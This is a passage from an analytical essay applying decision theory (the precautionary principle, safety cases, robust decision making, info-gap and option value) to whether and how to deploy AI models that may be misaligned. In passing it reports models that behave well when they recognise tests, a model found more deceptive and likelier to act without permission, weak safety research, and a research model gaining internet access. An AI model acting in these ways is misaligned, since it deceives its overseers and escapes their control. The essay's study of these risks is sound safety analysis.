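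| Outcome | Safer model | Riskier model |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (−10,000) | 1% | 2% |
| Ordinary benefit (100) | 98% | 1% |
| Large benefit | 1% | 97% |

If 2% counts as sufficiently more likely than 1%, the precautionary principle requires rejecting the riskier model, however large the benefit. By expected value, the riskier model is better if the large benefit is worth more than about 205 units. Anyone who thinks some benefit would be large enough to justify choosing the riskier model contradicts the principle.

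Peterson's original proof assumed that some change in the other outcomes would exactly offset a given change in the risk of catastrophe. Daniel Steel, who defends the principle, objected that nobody could identify the exact amount without being arbitrary. Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected that catastrophes and ordinary benefits may not be comparable at all. Stewart shows that the proof needs only one pair of options of this kind in which the riskier one is acceptable, so it doesn't need either assumption.

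Someone can consistently put avoiding catastrophe ahead of everything else and use expected value only to choose among options that are equally good in that respect, so this result doesn't show that the principle is incoherent. Paul Bartha and his co-authors have worked out such a theory. But few people could live by it, since almost any useful technology adds some risk of disaster. The proof therefore means that advocates have to say which trade-offs they accept. It doesn't affect the weak version, which doesn't rank options.

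Stewart suggests considering trade-offs first and precaution second. The developer keeps only the options that have the highest expected value at some probability in the range, then chooses the one whose minimum expected value is highest. If the probability of misalignment is between 0.1% and 10%, the first step eliminates bare deployment, which is best only below 0.06%. Holding back then beats guarded deployment, whose expected value could be as low as −114.5. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule skips the first step and gives the same answer. The two methods always agree in the running example because every option has its lowest expected value at the highest probability in the range, so the option with the highest minimum is also best at that probability and passes the first step.

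### Steel's requirement of proportionality

Steel's main reply to the paralysis argument is in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He keeps Manson's three parts and adds a requirement that the remedy be proportional to the threat, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly precautions among those that pass this test.

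Steel's main example is climate change. Suppose the rule is to restrict any activity that could cause a catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism. Greenhouse gas emissions meet that description, but Steel argues that a sensible policy to reduce them does not, because slower economic growth isn't a catastrophe and no plausible mechanism leads from the policy to one. The rule therefore supports the policy without also forbidding it.

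Safeguards for AI pass Steel's test just as easily, since the 5 units they give up fall far short of a catastrophe. The test also helps in the case of the careless rival. A limit of 1,000 units of harm rules out every option, so the developer has to abandon that limit as inconsistent. A limit of 2,500 allows only guarded deployment. A limit of 5,000 also allows holding back, but guarded deployment is more efficient because it gives up 5 units instead of 100 if the model is aligned.

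If the rival would cause only 1,900 units of harm, the answer depends on the limit. The developer must hold back if the limit is 1,950, but should deploy with safeguards if it is 5,000. Both limits are consistent, and Steel's two requirements don't determine which to use.

Phillips-Robins objects to any threshold of plausibility because officials who need probabilities to set it might as well use them to weigh costs and benefits. Sunstein objected to Gardiner's threshold in much the same way. Steel can answer that people often recognise a plausible mechanism without being able to assign it a probability. Undetected misalignment is a good example, since GPT-6 Astra had a fault that its tests missed.

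Steel shows that the precautionary principle doesn't have to be paralysing. His version gives good support to safeguards that sacrifice little, but whether to hold a model back still depends on how much harm people decide to tolerate.

### A legal duty to regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Their premise is that the precautionary principle is now a general principle of law that extends beyond the environment, since treaties also apply it to chemicals and biotechnology. Many AI experts warn of irreversible harm, and under the Rio Declaration their lack of certainty does not justify delaying action.

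International courts have treated precaution as a duty, not just a rule against using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. In 2011, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found that states sponsoring mining companies must take precautions even when the scientific evidence is insufficient, provided there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In 2009, the European Court of Human Rights relied on the precautionary principle when it found that Romania had violated residents' rights by failing to assess industrial risks seriously. Druzin and colleagues think the right to life could support similar claims about AI, with the advantage that courts already exist to hear them.

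Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the precautionary principle's status in international law is disputed. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general international law, and some scholars think it applies only to the environment. The strong version, which requires those proposing an activity to prove it safe, has even less support. Druzin and colleagues want AI developers to prove their products safe before selling them, but concede that shifting the burden of proof in this way lacks sufficient international backing. In a 2010 dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach doesn't necessarily reverse the burden of proof.

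The precautionary principle supports a right to regulate more strongly than a duty to do so. Trade rulings allow governments to base health measures on a respected minority of scientific opinion, and a state could defend restrictions on AI in a similar way. Any such duty would fall on states, and it wouldn't determine whether they should require safeguards or ban a model.

Druzin and colleagues also distinguish cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares ways of reaching a chosen level of protection, from cost-benefit analysis, which considers whether that level is justified. Suppose a regulator wants to keep the average harm from a misaligned model at or below 2,000. Safeguards achieve this for 5 units and holding the model back for 100, so cost-effectiveness analysis favors safeguards, but it doesn't show why the limit should be 2,000.

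### The case for cost-benefit analysis

Phillips-Robins would use cost-benefit analysis for catastrophic risks as well, and proposes adding them to Circular A-4, the White House guidance on how US agencies evaluate regulations. One reason is that agencies have relied on cost-benefit analysis for so long that trying to replace it is probably hopeless.

The other reason is that precaution is often too vague to guide policy. An official who wants to prevent the worst possible pandemic will find that no policy completely rules it out. A looser rule, to take some precautions, doesn't help the official choose between competing programmes or decide how much to spend. Like Harsanyi, Phillips-Robins finds maximin far too strict, since a regulator would have to reject a heart drug that saves thousands of lives even if the chance of a hidden danger were only 0.001%.

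These are good objections to the strong version and to plain maximin. But cost-benefit analysis can also fail to settle whether to hold back, as when credible estimates of misalignment range from 0.1% to 10%. Phillips-Robins would tell officials to improve their estimates, which is sensible where evidence is available. Phillips-Robins's proposal also requires agencies to explain in words why a policy makes sense whenever the numbers depend on tiny probabilities of enormous harm. A developer could do the same for safeguards by describing how a misaligned model might cause harm and where monitoring or access limits would stop it.

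### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Anthropic applied a precautionary rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required stricter protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models. It could not do so for Opus 4, so it activated the protections without having determined that the model could provide such help.

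In Manson's terms, the harm condition was catastrophic misuse, and the knowledge condition was that Anthropic couldn't rule out the relevant ability. The remedy was mild, since Anthropic still released Opus 4, with tighter security against theft and measures to block dangerous requests about weapons. The company put the burden of proof on itself, as under the strong version, but failing to meet it led to safeguards rather than a ban. Anthropic also called the step provisional, which left it free to relax the protections if later tests showed that the model didn't need them.

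The precaution was aimed at people who might misuse the model, not at misalignment, which limits what developers can learn from it. Testers can estimate how much a model could help with weapons by trying hard to get that help, but they can't establish its aims this way, because a misaligned model may behave well whenever it recognises a test. A rule requiring the stricter protections whenever a developer couldn't rule out misalignment would cover every frontier model.

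### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. If a developer must make a safety case before releasing a model, inconclusive evidence blocks the release, which might otherwise go ahead.

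OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, recommends requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power may not be possible for AI. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before public release. OpenAI accepts that its new requirements slow releases.

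The burden of proof determines who has to make the argument, while the standard of proof determines how convincing it must be. The World Charter for Nature sets the standard at full understanding, which no frontier model could meet. Safety cases have a lower standard. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a system is "safe enough" if it poses no unacceptable risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to deploy highly capable models only once it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Both standards require someone to decide how much risk is acceptable.

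One way to make the standard precise is to use the break-even probabilities. By expected value, the developer needs evidence that brings the probability of misalignment below 4.5% for guarded deployment, or below 0.06% for bare deployment. If the developer starts at 10%, the evidence must be about 2.3 times as likely to come from an aligned model as from a misaligned one to justify guarded deployment, and about 178 times as likely to justify bare deployment.

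A single test may provide very little of this evidence. With the earlier pass rates of 99% for aligned models and 95% for misaligned ones, the developer would need 21 independent passes to justify guarded deployment and 126 to justify bare deployment. If a misaligned model can recognise tests, the passes aren't independent, because the ability that gets it through one test will probably get it through the others. Safeguards greatly reduce the burden of proof, but a developer may still struggle to meet it by testing alone.

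OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges part of this difficulty, explaining that nobody can test a model in every possible situation, so the company relies on narrower tests and observations. In one of its studies, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use. The tests are therefore useful for comparing models, but a safety case has to show that a model is safe enough, not just safer than its predecessor.

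Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases rely too heavily on developers' failure to find faults shortly before release. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test planes don't crash. They want AI safety cases to cover a system from its design to its retirement, including how developers trained it and how they manage risk. Otherwise a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision someone has already made.

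OpenAI's guidelines cover training methods, containment, monitoring and the investigation of incidents. They also provide for written dissents and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the full list good but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries, among other things, that a list of known risks can leave out the one that matters. He would also give the board and technical staff the power to stop a model.

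OpenAI has shown that it will withhold a model. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to go ahead without permission. But because OpenAI had evidence against the model, the decision didn't depend on who bore the burden of proof. A harder test would be whether OpenAI withholds a model that has clean test results but a weak argument for its safety.

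It also matters who judges the argument. In a 1995 case about French nuclear tests, Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice argued that the party creating the danger should bear the burden of proof, because that party may hold most of the relevant information. For the same reason, outsiders can't easily check a developer's safety case unless the developer gives them access.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its work from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, is examining four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,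 had promised. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

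## Can a plan be chosen that works across a wide range of probabilities?

Outside assessors may narrow the range of probabilities that a developer has to take seriously, but they are unlikely to reduce it to one agreed number. Robust decision making starts from that range. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed the method around 2000 at RAND, an American policy research organisation, for deep uncertainty, where decision-makers don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them. As Lempert (2019) explains in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, analysts use computers to test strategies against very many possible futures, not to predict which one will happen.

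### How the method works

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early application of the full method, a study from 2000 in which Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should add technology subsidies to a carbon tax. They first built a computer model of an economy in which many different energy users make decisions that affect everyone's later choices. They then listed three options: a tax alone, a subsidy alone, and both together.

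Next they generated possible futures, each a different combination of values for the model's inputs. Some inputs were well known, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialisation, but others could only be placed within a range. There were far too many combinations to run, so they used a search program to pick 1,611 to represent the rest.

Robalino and Lempert measured each option's regret in each future to find out where it failed. The tax and subsidy together could do better than the tax alone if energy users had varied preferences and either the technology gained a lot from large-scale use or people learned about it by adopting it.

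Robalino and Lempert introduced probabilities only after this, mapping how likely severe climate damage and these economic effects would have to be for each policy to perform best. The combined policy performed best when both were at least moderately likely. In the last step, analysts search the full set of combinations for cases that contradict the result. If they find any, they revise the options and start again.

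### Fifteen futures for the developer

In the running example, the three options are already on the table. For the futures, we can combine five probabilities of misalignment with three figures for the share of the loss that safeguards avert, which makes 15. A real analysis would use thousands and would also vary the size of the harm. Regret here is the expected value of the best option in a given future minus the expected value of the option being judged. For deploying guarded, it is:

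| Share of the loss averted | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 3% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 58 | 415 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 115 |
| 95% | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the developer accepts a regret of up to 20, guarded deployment is acceptable in 12 futures, bare deployment in six and holding back in three. Guarded deployment fails at a 10% probability of misalignment unless the safeguards avert 95% of the loss, and it fails at 3% if they avert only half. Better safeguards would therefore remove all of guarded deployment's failures in the table.

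With the share averted back at 80%, we can also work out the largest regret over a whole range of probabilities:

| Range for p | Deploy bare | Deploy guarded | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 5% | 405 | about 10 | 100 |
| 0% to 10% | 910 | 114.5 | 100 |

Over the narrower range, guarded deployment has a much lower maximum regret than holding back. Its regret is 5 if the model is certainly aligned and 9.75 if p is 5%, whereas holding back has a regret of 100 if the model is certainly aligned. When the range extends to 10%, holding back has a slightly lower maximum regret.

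The preferred plan changes when the top of the probability range reaches about 9.3%, compared with 4.5% under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. Minimax regret over the two outcomes favours holding back regardless of the range.

The developer could instead deploy the guarded model for only about 48% of its intended uses. If benefits and harm both shrink in proportion, the largest regret across probabilities from 0% to 10% falls to about 55, roughly half that of either holding the model back or deploying the guarded model in full.

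Harm may not shrink in proportion to the number of users, though. A misaligned model that needs only one opportunity to cause harm could do as much damage with half the users. The partial release would then have a maximum regret of about 159, higher than that of either alternative. So a limited release is more robust only if it limits what the model can damage, and reducing the number of users may not do that.

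Choosing a robust plan can also reduce expected value, by an amount that depends on the developer's estimate of p. If that estimate is 1%, full guarded deployment is worth 74 units. Choosing the partial release as insurance against a p of 10% gives up about 39 of those units in expectation, and holding back gives up all 74. Adding safeguards to a bare deployment never gives up more than 5 units.

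### Info-gap analysis

Info-gap analysis works in the opposite direction. The developer starts with an estimate and a result that would be good enough, then asks how wrong the estimate could be before an option fails to deliver that result. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed the theory for cases where nobody can say how large the error might be. If r is the required expected payoff, an option's robustness is:

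the largest α for which the option's expected payoff is at least r at every p within α of the estimate

If p is estimated at 0.1% and the required payoff is 0, bare deployment still meets the requirement when the estimate is too low by up to about 0.9 percentage points, and guarded deployment when it is too low by up to about 4.4. These errors bring p to the limits given earlier, about 1% and 4.5%. Holding back has a payoff of 0 whatever p is, so it meets the requirement however large the error.

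That makes holding back look unbeatable, but only because the requirement is so low. The table gives the highest probability of misalignment at which each option still meets a requirement:

| Required expected payoff | Deploy bare | Deploy guarded | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.05% | 0% | Never meets it |
| 50 | 0.50% | 2.1% | Never meets it |
| 0 | 0.99% | 4.5% | Always meets it |

Ben-Haim, in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, sees this dependence on needs as a general feature of decisions under uncertainty. He discusses an "innovation dilemma", in which a new technology looks better than the old one but is much less well understood. People should keep the old technology if it reliably does what they need, and change if it doesn't. A hospital that is satisfied with an older AI model therefore has less reason to accept a new one than a hospital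 whose patients need something the older model can't do.

Ben-Haim also argues that the more robust option is often more likely to succeed, even when nobody knows the odds. In the table, for example, if the required payoff is 50, guarded deployment succeeds at every probability where bare deployment does, and at some others. It is therefore at least as likely to succeed, whatever anyone believes about p.

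### The lake with an unknown tipping point

*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) compares these methods with the other rules on the same problem, that of an imaginary village beside a clear lake. Development makes the village richer but adds phosphorus to the water. Above some unknown concentration, the lake suddenly turns cloudy, possibly permanently.

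Lempert and Collins compared expected utility, the precautionary principle and three robust methods. The first robust method gives up a little of the best possible performance to depend less on assumptions, the second looks for acceptable results over a wide range of futures, and the third keeps options open. The three robust methods favoured similar plans. Lempert and Collins concluded that these methods capture the spirit of the precautionary principle while dealing with some of its shortcomings.

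ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university exercise that rebuilds the study, gives the details. The village gains 1 for each unit of phosphorus it allows and loses 10 for every year that the lake is cloudy. The tipping point lies between 0.3 and 0.9, and the best evidence puts it near 0.8. Each plan sets a starting level of pollution, a limit on how fast it may rise and a safety margin, and the village adjusts as it learns more about the lake.

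If the village fully trusts the evidence, its best plan starts with 0.31 units of pollution a year. A very cautious plan starts with about 0.01 and has twice the safety margin. If the tipping point is 0.9, the first plan is better by about 8. If it is 0.3, the village discovers its mistake only after the lake has turned, and the first plan is worse by about 293. The village should therefore choose the first plan only if it thinks a tipping point of 0.9 is at least about 37 times as likely as one of 0.3.

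These figures come from the exercise, which reproduced the main pattern of the original results but not all of them, and the cautious plan had to be estimated from a graph. Lempert and Collins counted a regret of up to 12 as acceptable. The first plan exceeds that limit if the tipping point is below 0.6, while the cautious plan stays within it wherever the tipping point is.

Lempert and Collins found that robust plans may be preferable when the uncertainty is deep enough and the village has enough options to choose from. The number of options matters for AI too. If the developer could only deploy without safeguards or hold back, the smallest regret it could guarantee for probabilities up to 5% would be 100. Safeguards reduce that to about 10 because they give the developer a third option, between the other two.

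### Trading average performance for better worst cases

McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) ran a larger test on climate policy in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*. They adapted a well-known model of the climate and the economy to include a possible shutdown of a major Atlantic current. They then generated 2,662 equally likely futures by varying four inputs, including how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and how much damage a shutdown would do.

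One rule chose the plan with the highest average well-being, W, across all the futures. Another also gave weight to the average of the worst 1%, choosing the plan with the highest value of:

β × average W + (1 − β) × average W in the worst 1% of futures

Here β is the decision maker's confidence in the probabilities. When β is 1, the rule is expected utility, and when β is 0, only the worst futures count. A third rule maximised the overall average while keeping the average of the worst 1% above a set floor. These rules closely resemble Hodges and Lehmann's compromises, but McInerney and colleagues avoid depending on a single extreme case by averaging the worst 1%.

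Under expected utility, the model cut emissions by about 15% in 2015 and 40% in 2100. With no confidence in the probabilities, the cuts were more than 20% in 2015 and about 80% in 2100. The two cautious rules produced practically the same set of compromises between these two levels.

McInerney and colleagues measured results on a scale where 0 was the worst outcome of doing nothing about emissions and 100 was the best. Across all the compromises, the overall average changed by no more than about 3 points, while the average of the worst 1% rose from below 50 to above 60. Most of that improvement lowered the overall average only slightly. At the most cautious end, however, the overall average dropped sharply for very small gains in the worst 1%, so a decision maker might well stop just before that point.

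The robust plans weren't always better. The expected-utility plan did best when the climate turned out to respond weakly to carbon dioxide and worst when it responded strongly. McInerney and colleagues deliberately did not say which rule people should use.

Adding safeguards improves the developer's worst case by 1,600 times what it gives up, so it resembles the part of this trade-off where a small sacrifice brings a large gain. Holding back has a ratio of about 21 to 1, which is closer to the end where the same gain requires a larger sacrifice, though that alone doesn't make it wrong.

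### Does the choice of futures smuggle in probabilities?

Mogensen and Thorstad worry that robust methods, which are meant for people who have no reliable probabilities, implicitly rely on probabilities anyway. To call an option robust because it succeeds in most futures, an analyst has to decide how much each future counts, and counting them equally has the same effect as treating them as equally likely.

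Guarded deployment was acceptable in 12 of the 15 futures and holding back in three. Changing the five probabilities to 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, with everything else the same, makes holding back acceptable in nine futures and guarded deployment in only eight. The ranking reverses because the new list contains more high probabilities, even though there is no new evidence about the model.

Using a range of probabilities instead of a list of futures doesn't obviously help. Savage pointed out that someone who assigns probabilities to different probabilities can average them into a single number, as the developer did earlier when weighting two advisers. Lempert and Collins's method of giving up some performance to depend less on assumptions can also amount to averaging. In the university exercise's version, the village gives weight z to a plan's regret under its best evidence and 1 − z to its regret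 under the most pessimistic view. If the developer's probability is 1% on its best evidence and 10% on the most pessimistic view, guarded deployment wins when z is above about 61%. At that weight, the weighted average of the two probabilities is 4.5%, the same break-even point as before.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial reply. Someone with poor evidence may reasonably have a vague opinion, which a set of probabilities represents as a whole. If no member of the set is the "true" probability, the share of the set that favours an option isn't the probability that the option is right. They are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because people who use robust methods often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests there is a correct one. The reply also fails when analysts count possible futures rather than probabilities, since exactly one future will happen.

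A choice is easier to defend when one option succeeds at every probability where another does, as guarded deployment does when the required payoff is 50, because the weighting of the probabilities then doesn't affect which option is safer. Guarded deployment and holding back each succeed at probabilities where the other fails, so even with robust methods, someone choosing between them has to judge how seriously to take the high probabilities.

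Lempert and colleagues have described their method as a way to reduce a complicated problem to a few important trade-offs for people to consider, not to determine the best strategy. A developer who used it this way would return to the two questions that expected value left open, which are easier to argue about than every possible future of AI.

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why an option should only have to be acceptable, rather than best, in many cases. They compare the probabilities in a range to voters. If 60% of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone, the combined policy wins. But if a second, very similar combined policy is added, the 60% may split evenly and the tax wins. Letting people approve every policy they find acceptable avoids this. Likewise, safeguards shouldn't look less attractive because a developer adds a second guarded design.

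There is little evidence on whether the method leads to better decisions. Its developers accept that this needs testing, but the studies that Mogensen and Thorstad cite examine how people use and perceive the tools, and the long-term results of the policies aren't known yet.

### Is info-gap only a local test?

Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of info-gap, thinks it is unsuited to severe uncertainty. In a series of *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), he compares the unknown truth to a point somewhere on a page. If we have no idea where the point is, a guess in the middle of the page is no better than any other. Yet info-gap analysts measure how far they can move from that guess before an option fails. An option may do well within 12 centimetres of the guess but badly on the rest of the page.

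The calculation is also closely related to maximin. For a given size of error, an option passes only if its worst result within that distance of the estimate is good enough. The calculation applies worst-case reasoning only within this range, which it widens until the option fails.

Ben-Haim replies that maximin needs a meaningful worst case, while info-gap is for people who can't say how bad things might get. He argues that people can have confidence in an option far from the estimate if it tolerates a very large error, but not if it tolerates only a small one. He concludes that starting from an estimate doesn't make info-gap a local theory.

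In the running example, Ben-Haim has the stronger argument when the choice is between deploying with and without safeguards. Both options get steadily worse as p rises, so for a required payoff of 0, the limits are 4.5% with safeguards and 1% without, for any developer's estimate below 1%. A poor estimate changes the measured distance to each limit but not which limit is higher.

Sniedovich's warning matters more when the developer decides whether 4.5% is high enough. Guarded deployment can tolerate a probability 45 times the estimate of 0.1%. But if one of the advisers believes p is 10%, the developer already has reason to consider a value at which the option fails. An info-gap analyst can calculate where an option fails, but needs other evidence to judge whether the true probability might lie beyond that point.

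A developer can often check the whole range of probabilities. In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, Hall, Lempert and colleagues compared info-gap with robust decision making by applying both to paths for greenhouse gas emissions. According to the draft abstract quoted in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, the two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. Sniedovich objected that the study had only 2,662 possible sets of inputs, so the researchers could have tested every one. He seems right for a problem that small, and a developer with a payoff table can do the same.

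### RAND's strategies for AI

RAND has published two AI strategies meant to cope with many possible futures. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) is about the race between countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and to keep its leaders' long-term options open.

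Frelinger and Mueller would keep options open by making the country's AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and by preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They do not aim to win the AI race or slow it down. Keeping options open was also one of the robust methods in the lake study, but RAND's summary of the strategy mentions no simulations or formal robustness analysis. Its argument is inspired by how the Cold War nuclear rivalry became more stable.

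*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) comes a little closer to the method by describing four hypothetical futures in which AI brings large benefits but causes damage of different types and scales. Jackson argues that a country or company that handles AI accidents well could eventually overtake one that adopted advanced AI first, because what matters is the benefit left after subtracting the harm from accidents.

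This is a sensible argument for resilience, but it uses traditional scenario planning, in which people write a handful of futures themselves. Four futures can illustrate when resilience is valuable, but they are far too few for robust decision making, which searches for unexpected combinations of conditions that would make a strategy fail.

Neither strategy addresses how heavily to guard one particular AI model. To analyse that formally, a developer would need a model of how misaligned AI gets from an opening to serious harm and how safeguards change the chance of that harm. McInerney and colleagues started from an established climate model and still varied only a few of its uncertain inputs. AI developers have less to build on, though records of real incidents could supply some of the inputs, such as how often a blocked AI model tries another route and how long staff take to stop it.

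## Can too much caution be undone when too little cannot?

A developer who withholds a model this month can still release it next month, but one who releases it may be unable to reverse any harm it causes. Many arguments for caution use this asymmetry to conclude that, when nobody knows whether the model is misaligned, the developer should risk the mistake that can be corrected later. This reasoning works only if the developer learns something useful by waiting and loses little that it can't recover later.

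### The value of choosing later

In the 1970s, economists studying whether to build on wild land worked out the value of waiting. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that comparing average benefits can lead people to start irreversible projects too readily when they could learn more first. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

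Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a short derivation. Suppose the owner of some wild land can develop it now or leave it alone for a year, and development is permanent. Let D be what developed land will be worth next year, and W what wild land will be worth. An owner who must settle next year's use today can expect the larger of the two averages. An owner who learns the values first can pick the better use each time. Option value is the difference:

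option value = E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W])

The option value is never negative, because someone who learns the values can ignore them and do what they would have done anyway. Suppose developed land will be worth 10, and wild land will be worth 30 if a useful plant grows there and 0 if not, with equal chances. An owner who can't find out whether the plant grows there leaves the land wild and expects 15. An owner who can find out develops the land only if the plant isn't there, and so gets 30 half the time and 10 the other half. That averages 20, so the option value is 5.

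Fisher and Hanemann applied the idea to a remote part of Mexico where researchers had found a wild relative of corn that might lead to a perennial crop. In their partly hypothetical figures, development had expected future benefits of $3.1 billion and preservation $0.8 billion. Keeping the choice open was still worth $0.33 billion, so development should start only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

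### Waiting before a guarded deployment

Deploying a model is like developing the land if the harm from a misaligned model is permanent. Suppose the developer can study the model for a few months first, which costs 10 units whether or not the model is aligned. If it is misaligned, the study reveals this 60% of the time, and there are no false alarms. The developer withholds the model after a warning and otherwise deploys it with safeguards. This plan is worth:

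95(1 − p) − 2,000 × 0.4p − 10 = 85 − 895p

Deploying immediately with safeguards is worth 95 − 2,095p. Waiting is worth 1,200p − 10 more, so it is the better choice when p is above 10/1,200, or about 0.8%.

| Probability of misalignment | Deploy guarded now | Wait, then deploy guarded unless warned | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92.9 | 84.1 | 0 |
| 1% | 74.1 | 76.1 | 0 |
| 5% | −9.8 | 40.3 | 0 |
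| 10% | −114.5 | −4.5 | 0 |

At a 5% probability of misalignment, a developer who had to decide immediately would hold the model back. Waiting for a study first is worth about 40 units, because a study that finds nothing lowers the probability to about 2%, where guarded deployment is a good choice. If the developer can wait, they should give up on the model only when the probability is above about 9.5%, rather than 4.5%.

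Safeguards and waiting partly substitute for each other. A developer without safeguards would gain more from the same study, since the study could prevent the whole loss of 10,000, and waiting would beat immediate deployment at any probability above 0.17%.

All of this value comes from what the developer learns. If the study could never reveal misalignment, waiting would be worth 85 − 2,095p, which is always 10 less than immediate guarded deployment. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a guide to using these ideas in environmental policy, likewise says that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

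A study that reveals very little is almost as bad. If it catches a share d of misaligned models, waiting is better than deploying at once with safeguards by 2,000dp − 10. When d is below about 11%, waiting is never the best choice. The developer should instead deploy at once if the probability of misalignment is low and hold back for good if it is high. Weak studies are a real concern because the standard alignment evaluations mentioned earlier failed to distinguish production models from deliberately misaligned ones. A developer who waits and then repeats the same tests may learn nothing.

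Arrow and Fisher also assumed that the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Fisher and Hanemann call this "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985). Researchers can learn this way by improving their tests while a model stays out of use, but some faults appear only when people work with it. OpenAI's staff, for example, discovered that GPT-6 Astra did poor work on safety research when they tried to use it for that purpose. A developer can learn more about such faults from a staged release than from waiting, provided that early users can't suffer the harm it wants to avoid.

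### Slower adoption when harm is irreversible

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends the reasoning to a whole economy, in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses (a "disaster"), and then some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back.

In simplified form, a sector should adopt the new technology when:

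extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss from being unable to switch back

Here μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero and each should adopt the technology as soon as it became more productive. Acemoglu and Lensman assume society is risk-neutral, so the caution in their model comes entirely from irreversibility.

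The probability μ that a disaster is coming falls as time passes without one. If μ starts at 10% and a disaster would take two years to arrive on average, μ falls to about 3.9% after two years without a disaster. Society should therefore start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as it grows more confident.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster improvement can be a reason to adopt the technology more slowly. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's abilities, faster improvement means more harm when the technology goes wrong. It also makes the future benefits larger, so a short delay matters less. In the early years, however, the new technology's growing lead over the old one can outweigh both effects.

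Private firms adopt the technology too quickly in this model if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would tax each sector according to the harm it could cause. If regulators can't set separate taxes, they can keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

For an AI developer, this supports allowing low-risk uses first. But the model also assumes that society learns equally fast no matter how few sectors adopt the technology, and that a sector loses only output while it waits. If people learn about AI mainly by using it, very slow adoption means slow learning. And some losses from delay are much harder to make up than lost output.

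### Two short interruptions in 2026

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to its report *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI resumed training and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. OpenAI could not recover the eleven days of work, but that loss is small if the new containment prevents even one serious escape.

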